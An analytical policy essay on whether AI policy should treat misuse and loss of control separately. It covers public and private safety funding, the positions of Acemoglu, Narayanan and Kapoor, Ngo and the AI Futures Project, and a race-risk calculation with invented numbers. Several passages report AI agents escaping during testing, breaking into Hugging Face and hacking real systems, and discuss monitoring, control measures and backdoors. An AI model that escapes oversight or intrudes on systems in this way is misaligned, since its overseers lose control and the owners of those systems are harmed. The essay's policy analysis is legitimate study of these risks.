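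The Alignment Project is the hardest case to explain if framing determines spending. The best explanation is that ministers had redefined alignment as a security problem, so the project followed from the new framing. Peter Kyle's letter to Parliament gives this some support. But if a security framing can justify both hunting criminals and studying the mathematics of honest AI, it can't be used to predict which of them a government will fund. A weaker claim still holds. Officials who stress hostile users tend to cite them in new budget requests, as NIST did for CAISI, while research that staff already consider important can continue under almost any label.

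Overall science budgets may influence American research into controlling AI more than framing does. The House Science Committee's briefing for a July hearing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), noted that Trump had requested $4 billion for NSF in 2027, a cut of $4.8 billion. It also described NSF as the largest federal source of money for university research in computer and information science in 2024. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would cut NSF by $1.75 billion and nearly double the budget of BIS. Cuts this large would probably hurt academic work on alignment along with geology and astronomy, without anyone deciding that loss of control was unimportant.

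The same annual bill funds BIS, NIST and NSF, so they compete to some extent, but it would be wrong to say that BIS took NSF's money. The House bill's increase for BIS is about an eighth of its cut to NSF, and the committee used much of the rest of the bill for things like prisons and police.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some public spending reduces both dangers, and advocates often asked for it in terms that fit either. In April 2026 a coalition of 26 organizations asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI. The signers included ARI (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the AI Policy Network and the software company Workday. They mentioned interpretability and testing in their letter but based their case mainly on American competitiveness. ARI, at least, did not treat the two kinds of spending as rivals. It sent its letter supporting BIS the next day. Earlier,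 after the 2026 law passed, its president had praised the funding for risk evaluation and for "clamping down on chip smuggling" in a single sentence, according to ARI.

Interpretability research is probably the best thing to fund for someone who worries about both the people who use AI and AI itself, since it might expose planted backdoors as well as unintended aims. Protecting the files that make up a model also helps with both dangers, since it can stop a thief from taking them and the model from copying them elsewhere.

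Incident reporting is inexpensive and covers both dangers if the government defines incidents broadly. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would have NIST collect voluntary reports of security weaknesses and other failures in AI systems. The database could include cases where attackers manipulated a model and cases where a model acted against its operator's instructions. CAISI would be an obvious place to study the reports, but the work would require funding for staff.

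Even BIS could help against uncontrolled AI. An agreement to limit the training of very powerful systems would need people who can locate advanced chips, and BIS is training people to do much the same thing. The administration has not given this possible benefit as a reason for the money. The officers it wants to hire would look for smugglers, and their work would not cover an American company that lost control of a system running on its own chips.

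The $30 million that Congress gave the National AI Research Resource pilot in 2026 is also indirect funding for safety. The program gives scientists access to computing power and data, which university alignment researchers often lack. It could help them, but Congress did not reserve any of the money for safety.

### What private money paid for

Philanthropy and companies paid for much of the research on controlling AI that governments did not fund. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical research on AI safety. That was four times the most that CAISI, the federal center with the best claim to this work, could receive from Congress in 2026.

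Private funders did not clearly separate the two dangers either. Open Philanthropy also paid for RAND's work on biosecurity, and in October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, said it would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". Resilience could mean protection from hackers, from AI systems that nobody controls, or from both. The foundation did not say how much would go to each, and it gave no schedule, so the commitment is less firm than an appropriation.

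Companies also pay for alignment research in their own laboratories, where they can study their best models and use the results at once. They don't publish budgets that can be fairly compared with those of AISI or CAISI. A company can count training a chatbot to follow instructions as alignment work, even though it also makes the product easier to sell. Public money matters most for research with no such commercial use, such as checking whether a model that passes every test is hiding something, or finding that a rival's safety method works better than the company's own.

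## Should policy keep the two dangers apart?

Policies meant to prevent harm should treat dangerous users and dangerous AI systems separately, because screening out dangerous users does not stop a system from misbehaving when its users mean well. The distinction matters much less once an AI agent is attacking something, since most defenses work regardless of who or what started the attack. People who think one danger deserves nearly all the attention usually rely on a forecast of how well developers will be able to direct their systems. The events of 2026 led some of them to revise that forecast.

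### Who controls the AI?

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, argued for focusing on people in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), a column that the Oman Observer reprinted. He wrote that any technology can do good or harm, so what matters is who controls it, what they want and which rules bind them. He argued that no amount of safety research would have stopped a driver from using a car as a weapon at the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia.

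Acemoglu answered people who fear superintelligence with a thought experiment. In it, AGI arrives in some year T, perhaps 2040, and AI doesn't act on its own before then. A year before T, AI is already extremely capable, and people, whom he called Corporation X, still control it. Corporation X could destroy democracy if it wanted to. It might also do so unintentionally, for example by enriching its shareholders until inequality undermined elections. Safeguards in the model wouldn't matter, because Corporation X could use its own technology however it liked, and a competitor might only make it more ruthless. Acemoglu concluded that even perfect alignment would not make the public safe without much stronger control over technology companies and governments.

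Acemoglu's argument shows that alignment isn't enough, but not that it matters less. Human misuse always comes first by definition, because he stipulated that if AI became "self-acting" before AGI, that earlier day would count as T. But T could come soon, and the danger that comes second could still be the larger one. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, so in a weak sense T may already have passed.

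Acemoglu has since moved partway toward the other side. In August 2026 he told Lichtenberg that people who still thought AI merely parroted its training data had their heads in the sand (*Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, 2026). Gans's *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026) reports that by October Acemoglu accepted that current models do things misaligned with human objectives. He blamed "distorted intelligence", a product of how companies train their models, rather than superintelligence. Agenda Magasin's *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026), a Norwegian version of one of his columns, compares AI to a car with an impressive engine but no reliable steering or brakes, which probably shouldn't be on the road yet.

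That complaint is about the AI system itself, but Acemoglu also asks, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" Those questions would remain even if engineers solved alignment, because someone would still have to decide whose orders a perfectly obedient system follows.

### Defenses outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect people and organizations to remain in control, but they focus on where to put the defenses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a model often lacks the context to identify a harmful request. In phishing, for example, an attacker collects public information about an employee, asks a model to write a persuasive email, and later uses the password that the employee gives away. Marketers ask for persuasive emails too, and the request doesn't show how the attacker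 will combine the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mostly on email filters, browser warnings and staff training. They would also screen orders for materials that could be used to make biological weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they considered, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They thought research might resolve that uncertainty, just as further measurements did for an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. In the meantime, they expected organizations to trust AI with important decisions only after it had behaved well in less important ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible", the owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

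Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments can't simply compromise between the two fears. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it gives those few more power over everyone else. Releasing models openly spreads power and helps defenders, but one of those models could be a system that nobody can control. They suggest starting with measures that help either way, such as early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

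The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that restricting the best models gains a few months at most before openly available ones catch up. It suggests that governments neglect broader defenses because those require legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict AI companies.

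*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, argues that this picture depends too much on cautious organizations and that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. A hospital might take years to approve an AI tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own, as 76 percent did in one study the paper cites. It argues that the users who matter most are governments, militaries and the AI companies themselves, which can use their newest models immediately.

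The July break-in supports this criticism, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before any customer could decide whether to trust them. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admitted that they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing AI and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they also wrote that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in, and that extra money would probably do more good if spent on control than on alignment. OpenAI's own technical report, as quoted by Axios, gives them some support by stating that some early signals "could have triggered an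 earlier response".

Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right about July, but that doesn't settle what would contain a more capable agent. They themselves call control an unsolved problem that needs more investment. The AI Futures Project had argued before the break-in that control without alignment wouldn't be enough.

### When good intentions don't help

For people who put loss of control first, it matters little who holds an AI system if nobody can direct it. A commenter on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online forum post, imagines someone who wants to use AI to become a dictator but fails to align it. The outcome would look much the same as if a well-meaning developer had failed, because "it doesn't matter what you wanted to do with the AI" if you can't achieve it. This is the best reason to treat alignment as the more basic problem.

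But control comes in degrees. The systems of 2026 did most of what people asked and sometimes did things nobody wanted, so both the user's motives and the system's aims affected the result. Aligning a system successfully can also make it easier to misuse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warned, so a government that funded only alignment research might be worse prepared for Corporation X.

The post objects to both labels because "accident" seems to excuse developers who should have known better, and "misuse" suggests someone who wanted a catastrophe. It argues that most of the danger comes from ordinary selfishness, when people accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Alignment research and user screening don't change that incentive, but liability and regulation might.

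### Does the distinction fail once AI acts alone?

Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, he pointed out that people still mostly used AI as a tool, but that this was changing. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mainly by telling them to do something harmful. An agent given a harmful goal would then behave much the same as one that had chosen the goal itself.

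Ngo also thought much of the technical work on the two dangers was the same. Developers who monitor what an AI does can use much of the same equipment to monitor what users do with it. Looking for a model that will suddenly change its aims is like looking for a planted backdoor, since in both cases some input sets off very different behavior. For government policy, he thought the size of the group posing the danger mattered more than whether people or AI led it. Limiting open models might hinder terrorists who want a biological weapon, but a state will have the AI anyway, and open models might help others defend against that state. He therefore suggested worrying about any "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately.

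His argument works well for an attack in progress. If a criminal tells an agent to copy itself and rob banks, the banks need the same monitoring, patches and shutdown procedures as they would if the agent had thought of it alone. In three other situations the remedies still differ:

- Before an attack, a company can refuse the criminal an account, and the police can make an arrest. In July there was no such person to stop.
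- After an attack, a company that finds a malicious customer can ban that customer and keep serving the rest. If the model acted on its own, every copy may have the same fault, and the company may have to withdraw it.
- Giving a powerful hacking model only to trusted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is sensible if the danger is criminals. If the danger is the model, this puts it close to the world's most important software.

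Much of the prevention therefore happens at the first step, which Ngo sets aside. There is also a practical reason to keep separate terms for the two dangers. Another commenter on the forum post complained that newcomers assume the danger must be deliberate even after many corrections. Members of Congress often turned from uncontrolled AI to China within a few sentences, and a single term would make that even easier.

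### Harms that fit neither description

A biased hiring tool fits neither framing, because the employer may mean no harm and the software may work as its seller intended. Job losses and rising inequality don't fit either framing well. Leach's study of Senate hearings lends some support to critics who think both framings overlook such harms. She found beliefs there, such as the belief that AI is inevitable, that leave little room to ask whether a company should sell a product at all.

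Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and economic problems. The first three are mostly deliberate, so that part of the complaint is an argument for the wielder-centric framing. Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to criticizing both framings, writing that if AI is a normal technology, bias, job losses and the concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophes. Grossman (2026) made a similar complaint after the break-in, writing in October in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that AI's problems were multiplying but that none involved "a digital demon that kills us all".

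One reply is that a present harm doesn't disprove a future one. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a blog post about an earlier Acemoglu article, compares dismissing AI's future harms because of its present ones to dismissing future famines because climate change is already causing wildfires.

A more careful version of the complaint is about urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that most signers of the extinction statement must have thought runaway AI was a long way off, or they would have shut down their data centers. That inference looks weaker now. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Anthropic was still building AI.

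The critics have better evidence from institutions than from public opinion. Headlines about extinction did not consistently make readers care less about immediate harms, but when Britain's institute became a security institute, it dropped bias from its work and kept loss of control. The best remedy is probably to give bias and labor their own agencies and budgets, so that they don't depend on a security institute's priorities.

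### The race argument in numbers

People who argue for racing accept some added risk of losing control of AI in return for a better chance of staying ahead of a rival. This example uses invented numbers, with harms in arbitrary units, to show when that trade would be worthwhile.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Chance that China leads if the United States is careful | 40% |
| Chance that China leads if the United States hurries | 20% |
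| Harm to the United States if China leads | 100 |
| Added chance of losing control because of the hurry | 2 percentage points |
| Harm to the United States if anyone loses control | 500 |

Hurrying makes it 20 percentage points less likely that China leads, which is worth 0.20 × 100 = 20 units. The added risk costs 0.02 × 500 = 10 units, so hurrying pays. It stops paying when the added chance of losing control rises above 20 ÷ 500, or 4 percent. That limit falls as the harm grows:

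| Harm if control is lost | Added chance at which hurrying stops paying |
|---|---|
| 200 | 10% |
| 500 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |

The calculation assumes that China doesn't respond. If China hurries too and its chance of leading returns to 40 percent, the United States has gained nothing. If China's haste also adds 2 points of risk, the total expected loss to the United States is about 0.04 × 500 = 20 units.

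It also counts only American losses. If China leads, China presumably benefits, but losing control could hurt every country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* describes loss of control as a threat to human agency "regardless of which nation develops it". Suppose China and the rest of the world each lose 500 units as well. The world then loses 0.02 × 1,500 = 30 units from American haste, more than the 20 the United States gains, but a government that counted only the effects on its own citizens would still hurry.

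A shared harm also gives rivals a reason to help each other. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country benefits if its rival loses control of superintelligence. They note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In the example, a safety method that cut China's risk by one point would be worth 5 units to the United States. But if the method also made Chinese AI more useful and raised China's chance of leading by 5 points, the benefit would disappear.

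Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premise that the harm is shared. They expect the harm from accidents caused by careless use of AI to fall mainly on the country that allows it. They compare this to nuclear power, which never led to an arms race as nuclear weapons did. If so, each country already has a good reason to be careful. The argument is convincing for a faulty medical tool, but less so for an agent that can spread through the internet, and their analysis excludes military AI.

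Rendall and colleagues' "triple risk" adds war to the risks of losing the race and losing control. Governments can't measure AI capability as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war, or one might strike because it feared falling behind. If hurrying added one percentage point to the chance of a war that did 600 units of harm, its expected benefit would fall by 6 units. Hurrying would then stop being worthwhile at 2.8 percent instead of 4 percent. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about a preventive war, partly because both countries have nuclear weapons.

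They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public behavior. Suppose China has only a 10 percent chance of leading if the United States is careful, and hurrying halves that chance. The benefit of hurrying then falls to 5 units and the limit to 1 percent. A secret Chinese program would weaken this point, but American haste could also provoke China to race.

Aschenbrenner's case for a lead implies that hurrying might lower the chance of losing control, rather than raise it, if the United States then used its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes Washington would make safety a priority. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly thinks caution will matter most in the countries that adopt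 AI first.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject basing policy on calculations like these, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to estimate the probabilities. Even Hubinger's figure can't go in the table, since it is the total risk, not the extra risk from hurrying. The example shows what a government would have to believe to justify racing, but it can't settle whether the government should race.

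### What would change people's minds

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about whether security measures can contain agents with the wrong aims. If future escapes happen only at companies that skipped known precautions, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan's view. An escape from a well-protected laboratory would count against it, especially if the agents hid it well, because Kapoor and Narayanan are partly reassured by how badly the agents of 2026 hid what they did. On Apollo Research's scale, one case of "bounded" loss of control would be much stronger evidence than several more "deviations".

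Ngo's proposal depends on how often it matters who gave the first instruction. If investigators can usually trace an attack to a person and stop that person, governments should treat misuse separately. If they often can't tell whether people or AIs are in charge, the distinction will lose much of its practical value. A company that used a well-aligned system to evade democratic control would support Acemoglu's view. Serious escapes by AI systems at companies under strict public oversight would suggest that he had put too much weight on who is in charge.

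The dispute over restricting models should become easier to judge once openly available models can hack as well as Mythos. If hospitals and utilities fix their security flaws fast enough to prevent a lasting rise in successful attacks, that would strengthen the case for defenses outside the model. If they can't, restrictions that delay such models by even a few months would look more valuable.

Evidence of a secret Chinese superintelligence program would strengthen the case for racing, and verified Chinese limits would weaken it. Aschenbrenner's version of that case depends on the leader slowing down substantially while it is clearly ahead. The evidence on present harms will come from what agencies give up when they take on more work on uncontrolled AI. If they drop work on bias, as Britain did, the critics will have a second example.
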